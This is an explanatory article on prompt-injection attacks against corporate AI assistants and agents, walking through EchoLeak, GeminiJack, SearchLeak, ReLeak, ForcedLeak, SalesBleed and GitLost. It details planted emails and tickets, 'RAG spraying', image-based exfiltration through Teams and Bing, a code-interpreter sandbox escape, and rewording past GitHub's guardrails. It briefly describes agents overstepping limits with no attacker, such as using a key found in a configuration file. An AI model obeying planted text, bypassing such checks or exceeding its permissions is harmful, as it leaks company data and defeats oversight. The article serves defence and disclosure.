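# Attacks on corporate AI systems that already hold legitimate access

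## Why an AI system with legitimate access is a target

Many companies have connected AI assistants to their own mail, files, code, customer records and cloud services. These embedded AI systems can search company documents to answer an employee's question or summarize a week of correspondence. Some are agents, which can also take actions through other software, such as sending a reply, closing a support ticket or changing a customer's record. Companies usually grant the access these tasks need in advance and leave it in place, because an assistant that asked for permission to open every file would save little time.

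An outsider who wants a company's files has usually had to break into a machine or log in as an employee. If an AI assistant can already open the files, the outsider can instead try to get the assistant to fetch them. The outsider doesn't need anyone's password, so most of the alarms that companies have built around passwords don't go off.

### How credential theft works

Credential theft means taking a password, session or key that lets the thief log in as someone else. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), drawn from the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that 13% of breaches began with credential abuse and 31% with the exploitation of software flaws. Many intruders who get in by other means then use somebody's account, so the 13% figure understates how much intruders rely on logins. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a commentary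 from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage.

*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) follows one such campaign from the first phone call to the ransom note. The group behind it targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK. A caller rings an employee, often on a personal mobile, poses as the IT help desk and says the company is moving to a new login method. The employee types a name and password into a convincing copy of the company's sign-in page, and the attackers enter them into the real page at the same moment. When the real page requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone, the employee supplies that too, believing it is part of the set-up. The attackers immediately register their own device as a second factor so that they can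 come back without another call.

Once inside, attackers use single sign-on, which lets one login open many applications, to move from mail to file stores to customer databases. In several cases they searched for words such as "confidential" to find what was worth stealing. Then they switched from a browser to scripts, and in one case took more than a million files.

Other thieves buy stolen logins. Infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect saved passwords, supply brokers who package and sell the logins. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had suffered it within 95 days of the attack.

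Multi-factor login is the main defence against all this, though the BlackFile calls got past its common forms. Larsen and colleagues recommend security keys or passkeys, which work only with the genuine site, so a copied page collects nothing useful. The next defence is alerts on unusual sign-ins. Microsoft, whose Entra service manages logins for many companies, documents many of these. One compares each sign-in with the networks, locations and devices in the user's history, after a learning period of at least five days. Another looks for "impossible travel", where one account is active in two distant places in less time than the journey would take. Others flag connections through anonymising services, or the use in an unexpected place of a token, a piece of data that software presents to a service to prove it has access. A few cover activity after login, such as opening an unusual number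 of sensitive files or setting up a rule that forwards all mail to an outside address.

The BlackFile group left traces that such alerts can catch. Its scripts appeared as Microsoft Office in one field of the log and as a Python program in another, and they connected from commercial VPNs and hosting companies. Some of the copying was harder to spot because the log recorded the stolen files as "accessed", an entry that many security teams treat as harmless. Nearly all of these signals arose because the attackers had to come in from outside, with the wrong device, address or program.

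### How an embedded AI system gets its access

An AI assistant can use a user's permissions or have its own. Using a user's permissions is a form of delegated access, in which a person or company authorizes software to act for them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, works this way. When an employee types a request, Copilot searches the mail, chats and documents that the employee can open, adds what it finds to the request, and sends the combined text to a language model, which writes the answer. Microsoft calls the search step "grounding", but the more general term is retrieval.

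Copilot can retrieve only what the employee could open by hand. But someone who has worked at a company for ten years can open far more than they have ever read, including folders that a colleague once shared too broadly, and Copilot can search all of it at once. The multi-factor check that the employee passes before using Copilot verifies their identity but does not affect what the search then retrieves.

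An agent that watches network logs overnight has no signed-in user whose permissions it can use. Companies give such an agent a non-human identity, which is an account or token that belongs to software, and administrators assign the roles that determine what it can access. Microsoft blocks agents from holding some of the most dangerous permissions, including full control of all user accounts. It also advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, warning that sign-in detection, which learns from human habits, works less well when an agent uses the account.

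Agents act through tool calls, which are requests by the model for software to do something, such as read a file or send a message. In Microsoft's Foundry service, where companies build agents, a call by an agent with its own identity sets off an exchange of tokens that Microsoft describes in four stages:

1. The hosting service proves to Entra that it may act for this class of agent.
2. Entra issues a token that identifies the particular agent.
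3. The hosting service trades that token for another, valid only for the service that the agent wants to use, such as a file store.
4. The file store checks the token and the agent's assigned role, and grants or refuses the request.

With this design, nobody needs to paste a password into the agent's instructions, and a token for the file store will not open the mail system. But the checks cover only which agent is calling and what its role allows. If a stranger's text prompted the call, the checks still pass and the file store returns the file.

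Practice in this area has not settled. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft on identity for agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and its project on the subject is still taking comments.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew about this kind of fault long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare let it save them by giving it permission to write to files in its home directory, which also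 held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the bills.

The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority in this way.

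Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in its home directory, but a customer might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep updating the list. The code had been correct when it was written, and went wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which authority it was using, and soon found that some applications needed more than two.

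Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer without permission to write to the billing file could not have passed on a capability for it.

Like the compiler, a company assistant combines authority from one party with requests that may come from another. It has a further weakness because its language model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the file name in a separate slot. The model then predicts what comes next. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing someone else's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025,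 gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it.

The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can't run the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because nothing inside the model separates commands from data, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

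The claim that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" is based on how the models work and has not been proven. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training models to put the user's instructions first and by marking retrieved text as data. Whether that is enough depends on what the assistant can reach and how often an attacker can try. Even a defence that fails only once in a thousand attempts may be inadequate, because sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

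### An example: the supplier's email

A hypothetical pump maker buys its seals from several suppliers. One of its buyers uses an assistant with delegated access to her mailbox and the shared files. A supplier emails her a quotation, and the message includes instructions for the assistant to look up what rival suppliers charge and put the figures in its reply.

On its own, the supplier can email the buyer and read her replies, but it cannot open a folder, search her mail or see another supplier's quotation.

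The assistant can reach:

- the buyer's whole mailbox, including her correspondence with the rival suppliers
- their quotations and contracts in the purchasing folders
- budgets, forecasts and anything else on the shared drive that her account can open.

On Monday the buyer asks the assistant to compare the seal quotations and answer the supplier. Retrieval correctly includes the supplier's email, which contains one of the quotations. If the model follows the planted text, it uses the buyer's permissions to gather the rival prices and writes them into the reply. The reply is then the exfiltration channel, the path by which data leaves the company. The buyer would have a chance to notice the prices if the assistant only drafted the reply, but not if it sent mail unattended. The attack doesn't require a mistake by the buyer either. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers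 disclosed in 2025, needed no click from the victim.

Set against the usual login defences, the episode compares with an ordinary theft of the buyer's password as follows.

| Defence | Thief with the buyer's password | Hijacked assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Thief must capture or relay the second proof | Buyer has already passed it |
| Unfamiliar device, network or location | Likely to fire | Silent |
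| Impossible travel | Fires if the buyer is active far away | Silent |
| Anonymising service | Fires if the thief uses one | Silent |
| Token in an unexpected place | May fire if the thief reuses a stolen session | Silent |

No login alert fires in the right-hand column, because there has been no new login. Alerts on later activity might catch the attack if the assistant opened thousands of sensitive files, but the supplier wants only three price lists, and the buyer's assistant opens that many on a normal Monday.

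David C relays a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant would drop to the supplier's privileges when it read the email, and the attack would fail. But the buyer's request would fail too, because comparing quotations requires access to both the supplier's email and its rivals' prices. That combined access makes the assistant both useful to the buyer and open to attack.

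### Three routes to the same access

The supplier in the example instructed the AI system. The attacker contributed only text, and the software around the model worked as its makers intended. Here, a hijacked AI system is one that carries out an attacker's instructions using its own valid access.

An attacker can instead compromise the software around the model, which includes the program that runs it, the code libraries that program depends on, and the add-ons that extend it. These add-ons include MCP servers, which are connectors that offer tools and data to an AI system through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that add an ability to an agent. If the dishonest supplier had written the connector that the assistant uses to read mail, the connector would handle every message and could copy each one without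 the model ever reading any hostile text.

An attacker can also steal the tokens that the AI system holds and use them directly, without going through the model. This is still credential theft, but the credential belongs to a machine. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the security firm Mandiant's investigations during 2025, describes intruders who collect long-lived tokens, or who break into a software supplier and use the keys they find there to enter the supplier's customers' systems. With agents, a single theft can reach further. In Microsoft's design, a "blueprint" holds the credentials for a whole class of agents, while each agent holds its own permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that a thief with the blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent under it. Microsoft recommends storing no secret in the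 blueprint, which removes the easiest thing to steal.

A machine's account has no phone for approving logins and no user to notice an unexpected login prompt. But an attacker who uses a stolen token from another computer connects from an unfamiliar address, which defenders can detect if they monitor machine accounts as well as human ones.

Real intrusions can combine these routes. A tampered connector might send tokens to its author, and a planted email might induce an agent to reveal a key. Identifying the step that gave the attacker access is still useful because each route leaves different evidence: text that the system read, altered software, or a token used where it does not belong. It also distinguishes hijacking from ordinary credential theft. If a thief logs in with the buyer's stolen password and asks her assistant to find the contracts, the assistant is serving the account it was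 set up to serve. The assistant makes the thief's search easier, but sign-in alerts are as likely to catch the intrusion as any other login with a stolen password.

### Agents that misbehave with no attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking. For example, it might delete current contracts when a manager asks it to clear out old supplier folders, or it might lack permission to finish a job and use a key it finds in a configuration file. The log may look much like one from a hijacking, with a valid identity, a valid token and an action that nobody at the company wanted. In a hijacking, however, an outsider supplies the instruction and usually stands to gain from the result.

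Narrow permissions limit the harm whether the agent blundered or was attacked. To tell which happened, investigators need to know what the agent had read before it acted. A team that mistakes a blunder for an attack will waste some days looking for an intruder. Missing a real attack is worse, because the planted email stays in the mailbox, where the next search can retrieve it again.

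## Attacks through email and documents that an assistant reads

In early 2025, Aim Labs, a research team then part of the security company Aim Security, showed that the supplier's trick works on a real product. An outsider could send an employee one email, wait for the employee to ask Microsoft 365 Copilot an ordinary work question, and receive private company data on their own server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team built the attack, which it named EchoLeak. A zero-click attack needs no mistake or unusual action by the victim. Most earlier demonstrations either required the user to send a chatbot to a hostile page or could extract only very limited data.

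The attack requires five events in sequence: an outside message arrives, an employee's request causes the assistant to retrieve it, the model follows the instructions in it, the model's answer includes private data, and the answer transmits that data outside the company. If any step fails, the attacker gets nothing, so defenders can stop the attack at several points. Microsoft had put protections at more than one of them.

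### Arrival and retrieval

The attacker must first get text into a place that the assistant searches. Anyone who knows a user's email address can do this by sending a message. Mail filters look mainly for spam, infected attachments and links to known malicious sites, but the EchoLeak email was plain text and could come from any sender. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, assumes that an ordinary company's filters would deliver it. Blocking all email from unknown senders would also block messages from new customers.

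An email can affect Copilot's answer only if a search selects it. Copilot gives the model only a small part of the company's material, so the search must rank the attacker's message above most of the other content in the mailbox and shared files. Microsoft has not published how Copilot ranks results, so Ravia assumes a common design in which software converts each passage of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The software converts the employee's question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

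An email about one subject occupies one point, and only a question close to that point will retrieve it. An attacker could study the victim and guess what they are likely to ask, but Ravia expects this would rarely work. The Aim team instead wrote one long email that covered many routine office subjects. Search software usually splits a long text into passages, so the email would occupy many points. In the team's tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia calls the method "RAG spraying", from retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for searching before answering. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is hard to estimate how many emails or days a real attacker would have needed.

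Copilot can read only material that the employee may open, but this restriction does not stop a hostile email, because the email is in the employee's own mailbox. Excluding outside email from searches of internal files would have stopped this attack, but it would also have made Copilot less useful.

### Why the model followed the email

Microsoft had placed a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into categories, in front of the model. It was meant to block "cross-prompt injection attacks", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The EchoLeak email got through because it read like a request to its human recipient and didn't mention an AI system.

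Ravia attributes part of the problem to training data. Developers have few realistic examples of injected text, and attackers can write in any tone, on any subject and in any language. More data would not fully solve the problem, because business mail is full of instructions. A customer might normally write "please send me the latest figures", and that sentence becomes harmful when software acts on it without asking, instead of leaving a person to decide what to do. A classifier strict enough to stop every such sentence would also stop a good deal of legitimate mail.

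Once the email passed the classifier, the attack's success depended on the model. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, and Ravia notes that the model's skill with long, loosely worded instructions helped the attack. The email required several operations in order, and a weaker model might have confused them. Later models are better at this kind of task, but developers also train them to resist planted instructions, so a newer assistant could be easier or harder to hijack.

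Copilot normally lists the sources behind an answer, which could have exposed the attack. A user might have wondered why an answer about internal plans cited a stranger's email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot left it off the list. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken link or image.

### What an LLM scope violation is

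When the model writes its answer, its input contains both the stranger's email and the company's own material, which includes the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot has retrieved, and details such as the employee's name. The EchoLeak email directed the model to the most sensitive item in that material.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). It happens when instructions from an untrusted source cause the model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Instructions in an email from outside the company should not affect anything beyond that email. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, as Hardy's compiler did at Tymshare.

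Prompt injection was already an established term, but it covers everything from pranks to theft. Ravia wants a narrower category because narrow categories have led to good defences before. For example, programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which faulty software writes past the end of the memory set aside for some piece of data. When they treated overflows in one region of memory, the stack, as a separate problem, they found a specific defence, in which the program places a marker value on the stack and stops if that value has changed.

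A similar check for scope violations would have to establish whose words led the model to a given file. Suppose the pump maker's buyer asks her assistant to compare quotations. The assistant should then read the supplier's email alongside the rivals' prices. If it instead looks up those prices because of text in the supplier's email, that is a scope violation. The answer may look the same in both cases, and the model keeps no reliable record of which sentence it acted on. The term "scope violation" therefore describes the fault well but doesn't provide a test for it. Ravia recommends guardrail software from Aim for this purpose but gives no figures on how often it works.

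### How an answer can carry data out

The imaginary supplier received the prices in an email reply. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own when Aim Labs studied it, so the data had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen.

A web address can carry data in the text after the site's name. When a browser requests the address, the site's server receives all of it and normally writes it to a log. If a model puts a confidential figure into an address on the attacker's site, a single request for that address lets the attacker read the figure, even if no page loads.

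The simplest way to get that request is to have the employee click a link. To prevent this, Microsoft had made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into formatted text, and Markdown has several ways to write the same link. The filter caught the usual one but missed others that look identical on screen. This gap gave the Aim team a working attack that required one click.

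They removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image, since browsers fetch images automatically when they display a page. The filter had the same gap for images as for links, so the image stayed in the answer. However, Copilot's content security policy stopped the browser from fetching it. Such a policy is a list, sent by a website, of the places from which the browser may load images and other content. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list.

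The policy allowed requests to many of Microsoft's own services, however, and the team looked for one that would fetch an outside address. They found a SharePoint service that did so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found a service in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, that previewed outside pages and needed no invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server with the confidential text still in the address.

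The content security policy didn't stop the theft because it controls only the browser's own connections. The browser connected only to Microsoft, as the policy intended, and the final transfer took place between two servers. This also made the theft hard for the victim's company to detect, because staff watching the office network would have seen an employee's computer exchanging data with Teams, which happens all day.

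### How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak

Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the complete fix to May. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before the fix. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected.

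Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot then began to strip the overlooked link notation and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Stripping the notation closes a particular gap with almost no effect on the user. Excluding outside messages guards against wording that nobody has thought of yet, but an employee who asks what a customer said last week may get an incomplete answer.

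### The same fault at Google

Aim Labs argued that EchoLeak came from a general design rather than a mistake specific to Copilot. GeminiJack, which Noma Security disclosed six months later, in December 2025, supported that argument. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's mail, calendars and documents. An attacker could put instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee later ran a normal search, the assistant retrieved the planted text along with the genuine results, gathered private material as instructed, and put it in the address of an image that the employee's browser then loaded.

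Google fixed the flaw by changing how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems and by separating it from Vertex AI Search, a related product that had shared some of those systems. Although Google and Microsoft use different models, search software and filters, both had built assistants that place strangers' text and private files in one input and then display the result in a window that can load images.

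### SearchLeak, which needed one click

SearchLeak, an attack chain that the data security company Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, started with a link instead of an email. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a query as part of its web address so that people can save or share searches. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that Copilot treated this query as instructions as well as search terms. An attacker could put a request into a link and send it through any messaging service. When a signed-in employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the request with the employee's access.

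SearchLeak places the attacker's text where the employee's own request would normally be, so the attack doesn't depend on a search selecting the right email. Marking retrieved documents as untrusted would not have helped, because the model received the attacker's words as the user's. Advice to check links before clicking would have helped little, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Taler says that ordinary phishing filters let the link through for the same reason.

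Microsoft's safeguard for Copilot's answers acted too late. Copilot wrapped each finished answer so that the browser would show any web code in it as plain text, but the browser displayed the answer piece by piece while the model was still writing. An image near the start could therefore load before the wrapping took place. Taler proposes cleaning each piece before the browser displays it.

The content security policy then failed as it had in EchoLeak, but through a different Microsoft service. It let Copilot's page load images from Bing, which has a feature that looks up a picture from its web address. Bing's servers fetch the picture to do this, so the browser's request to Bing caused Bing to contact the attacker's server.

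In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and sent out its subject line. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes, which The Next Web notes tend to remain valid for several minutes, long enough for a thief to use one. SearchLeak could therefore enable credential theft by giving an attacker the second proof of identity that multi-factor login requires. The attack could also expose calendar entries, meeting notes and any indexed file that the employee could open.

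Microsoft published its advisory for SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on 4 June 2026. It rated the flaw critical and said that nobody had exploited it and that the company had already "fully mitigated" it. The flaw's numerical score is only 6.5, well below EchoLeak's, partly because the scoring formula gives lower scores to attacks that need the victim to act. Microsoft had used the same title a month earlier for an advisory on a different Copilot flaw.

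The SearchLeak advisory classifies the flaw as "command injection", the category also used for EchoLeak. Microsoft describes it as a failure to neutralize special elements in a command. This description fits the web code in the assistant's answer, which software can find and disable. It fits the planted request less well because an ordinary English sentence contains no special element to neutralize, so David C's objection to the comparison with database attacks applies here.

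### ReLeak and its three exits

Aim Security became part of Cato Networks in September 2025, and the EchoLeak team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that the employee never opens and a routine question that causes Copilot to retrieve it. They differ in how the data leaves.

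In one attack, Copilot placed confidential text in an image's address, the employee's browser loaded the image, and Bing's servers passed the request to the attacker. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, notes that the attack resembles SearchLeak, which had needed a click. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, weeks after Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated, so some path through Bing was evidently still open.

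Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document. Cato's researchers had it save a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers requested that address when they processed the new file in the background. In the tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. The employee did not need to open the document, and closing the chat window did not prevent the request. The content security policy could not block the request because the employee's browser did not make it.

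Copilot includes a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave. The researchers got past that isolation, and a program in the sandbox sent confidential data directly to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

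Microsoft closed the code interpreter route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The interpreter fix came four to seven weeks after Cato's report, and the Bing fix at least twelve weeks after it. Cato did not publish its findings until all three fixes were in place.

Microsoft's account of ReLeak is brief. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Microsoft rated the interpreter flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to act because the fixes are on its servers. On review, it raised its score for that flaw from 7.4 to 8.6. When Cato published, the official records for the other two flaws were still blank, so Microsoft's assessment of them was not yet public. Cato said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

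### What changed between EchoLeak and ReLeak

| Attack | Product | Trigger | Exit | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question retrieves an email | Image, through Teams | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| GeminiJack | Google Gemini Enterprise | Ordinary search retrieves a document, email or invitation | Image | By December 2025 | None publicly reported |
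| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot enterprise search | One click on a link | Image, through Bing | By 4 June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ReLeak, image | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question retrieves an email | Image, through Bing | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question retrieves an email | Link in a saved file, requested by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
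| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ordinary question retrieves an email | Direct connection from the code interpreter | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

Microsoft's patches between April 2025 and November 2026 mostly blocked routes by which data could leave the system. The EchoLeak fix dealt with the link notation that the filter had missed. None of the ReLeak attacks is reported to have used the Teams preview service. An attacker who copied the published EchoLeak method without changes would have failed.

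The earlier part of the chain changed much less. An outsider's email could still reach the model when a user asked an ordinary question, Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks, and the model still acted on what it read. The image exit also returned in a slightly different form. Ravia's 2025 list of permitted sites already included Bing, so anyone checking it for services that fetch outside addresses could have found Bing then. Taler now recommends this check to defenders.

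Copilot had meanwhile gained the ability to save files and run programs, which helped employees but also gave data new ways out. Agents in a related product, Copilot Cowork, could also email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Willison (2026) explains that although these messages went only to the user, they could include outside images, so opening one could send data to an attacker. That data could include download links that open a OneDrive file without a login. Two further attacks on Copilot from August 2026 gave the attacker a lasting hold on the assistant. They were Lahav's (2026) ChatMate, described in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, and CoSnitch, covered in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

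Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made", but Cato sells protection for AI systems and has a commercial reason to think so. Researchers also publish the attacks that work, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many the classifier blocks. The defences may well stop most crude attempts, but the same team got through them twice with the same kind of email. Antipov reports that on the second occasion AI agents, under the researchers' direction, wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. If software can do much of that work, finding the next variant will take less skill and time than finding EchoLeak did.

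The reports of no exploitation deserve different weights. Microsoft runs Copilot and the services that passed the data along, so it can search its own logs for suspicious requests. Its SearchLeak advisory lists exploitation as "No" but doesn't describe any such search. Cato can report only what it has seen or heard from others. A company hit by one of these attacks would probably have had nothing to tell Cato, because its employee would have seen a slightly odd answer or a stray document and continued working.

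## Attacks on agents that run code, handle tickets or change records

The researchers who attacked Copilot spent much of their effort finding a way to get data out through an answer. An attacker who hijacks an agent with tools may not have to do this. If the agent can post comments, the attacker can have it publish a confidential file as a comment. The attacker can also do harm without leaking data. If the agent has the necessary permissions, the attacker can use it to change customer records or run a program on an engineer's computer.

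### Where outside text enters an agent's work

Suppose the pump maker's online order page keeps failing, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the errors. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads its standing instructions, the engineer's request and a list of the tools it can use.
2. The model chooses a tool and writes a tool call, in this case a request for recent error reports.
3. The software around the model carries out the call with the agent's permissions.
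4. The software adds the result to the model's input. The model reads it and either makes another call or writes its final answer.

One task may repeat this loop dozens of times. In this example, outside text enters at step 4, because error reports contain whatever visitors' browsers sent. With an agent that handles support tickets, it enters at step 1, because a stranger's message starts the job. Once outside text has entered, the model may choose its next call because of the engineer's request or because of the stranger's text, and the call passes the permission check in step 3 either way.

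The loop also lets one planted message trigger several actions. The message can contain an instruction to run a search. The results come back to the model, which can copy them into a second call, so the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand what the data looks like.

### Return-to-tool

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Park calls this pattern "return-to-tool". Park defines it as a kind of indirect prompt injection in which an instruction planted in text the model reads causes an agent to call its authorized tools against the interests of whoever it works for.

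The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older attack on ordinary software. Once computers could stop attackers from running their own code, attackers learned to string together short pieces of code already in the victim's program. In Park's comparison, the approved tools are the pieces, and the attacker's text determines their order. Neither attack needs a foreign program that a scanner could find. The comparison is weaker on reliability, because a model may follow a planted instruction once and refuse it the next time.

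Park describes agents connected to a company's customer database. In one scenario, a support ticket causes the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has. The agent uses the database's own encryption functions, so the attacker can demand a ransom without installing any malware. In another scenario, the agent copies login tokens out of the database and into a public comment thread. Limiting which tables the agent can open protects only the tables it doesn't need for its job.

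A read-only connection should prevent the ransom attack, but only if the restriction works. Park found that a popular connector for the PostgreSQL database had a flaw that let commands bypass its read-only mode. The flaw had been public for more than a year, but few people had worried about it because nobody would trigger it by accident. An agent might trigger it if a ticket described the right commands. Users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software, though one company can account for many downloads. Trend Micro reported the flaw to Docker in January 2026, and the package disappeared from the library soon afterwards.

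### ForcedLeak: a sales form

Agentforce is Salesforce's system for building agents that work with customer records. In 2025, Noma Security showed that a stranger could reach those records through a form on a company's public website. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak, and Information Security Buzz gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

Companies use the form, Web-to-Lead, to collect enquiries from potential customers. Anyone can fill it in, and its description field has room for instructions. Salesforce stores each enquiry as a sales lead. The planted instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about that lead and the agent read them along with the rest of the enquiry. SC Media lists email addresses, details of pending sales and historical records among the data at risk.

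Salesforce had a list of sites allowed to receive data, but one domain on it had expired. An attacker could use that domain to receive stolen records, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had secured the domain again and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

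The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes a statement that the new control protects against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore stopped data from leaving but left the agent open to planted instructions. Ravia, whose team had found EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of the same attack.

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs got in through the same form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that their attack, SalesBleed, sent customer data out through DNS, the system that computers use to look up website addresses. A lookup can carry data in the requested name, and an attacker who runs the server for that name can read it. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that the agent could also post phishing messages in Slack, the workplace chat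 service, so employees would receive the attacker's message from their own company's agent. Salesforce has fixed these flaws too.

### GitLost: a public request on GitHub

GitHub, where many companies keep their code, released a feature called Agentic Workflows in February 2026. A team describes a job in plain English, and an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot does it whenever a chosen event occurs. The event can be a new issue, a message that reports a fault or asks for a change. If a project's code repository is public, anyone can usually post an issue there.

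In *GitLost*, Levi describes how Noma used an issue to access a private repository. The test workflow started when a person or program assigned the issue. Its agent read the issue's title and text, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automatic process assigned it, the agent fetched a file from the private repository and posted it in a public comment.

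The stolen file was a README, which usually introduces a project. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent also posted a README from a public repository, and that nobody had to approve its actions. An agent that can read a private README can probably read the source code next to it, so an attacker might be able to take more valuable files.

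Noma attacked its own repositories and used a workflow with broad permissions, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The experiment shows that this configuration is dangerous, but not that many companies use it. GitHub's guardrails refused the planted request when it stood alone. Noma tried variations until a small change of wording got the request past them, and a real attacker could do the same.

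Accounts of GitHub's response differ. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. Forkast reports that GitHub updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no security advisory. The update may have come after The Next Web's article.

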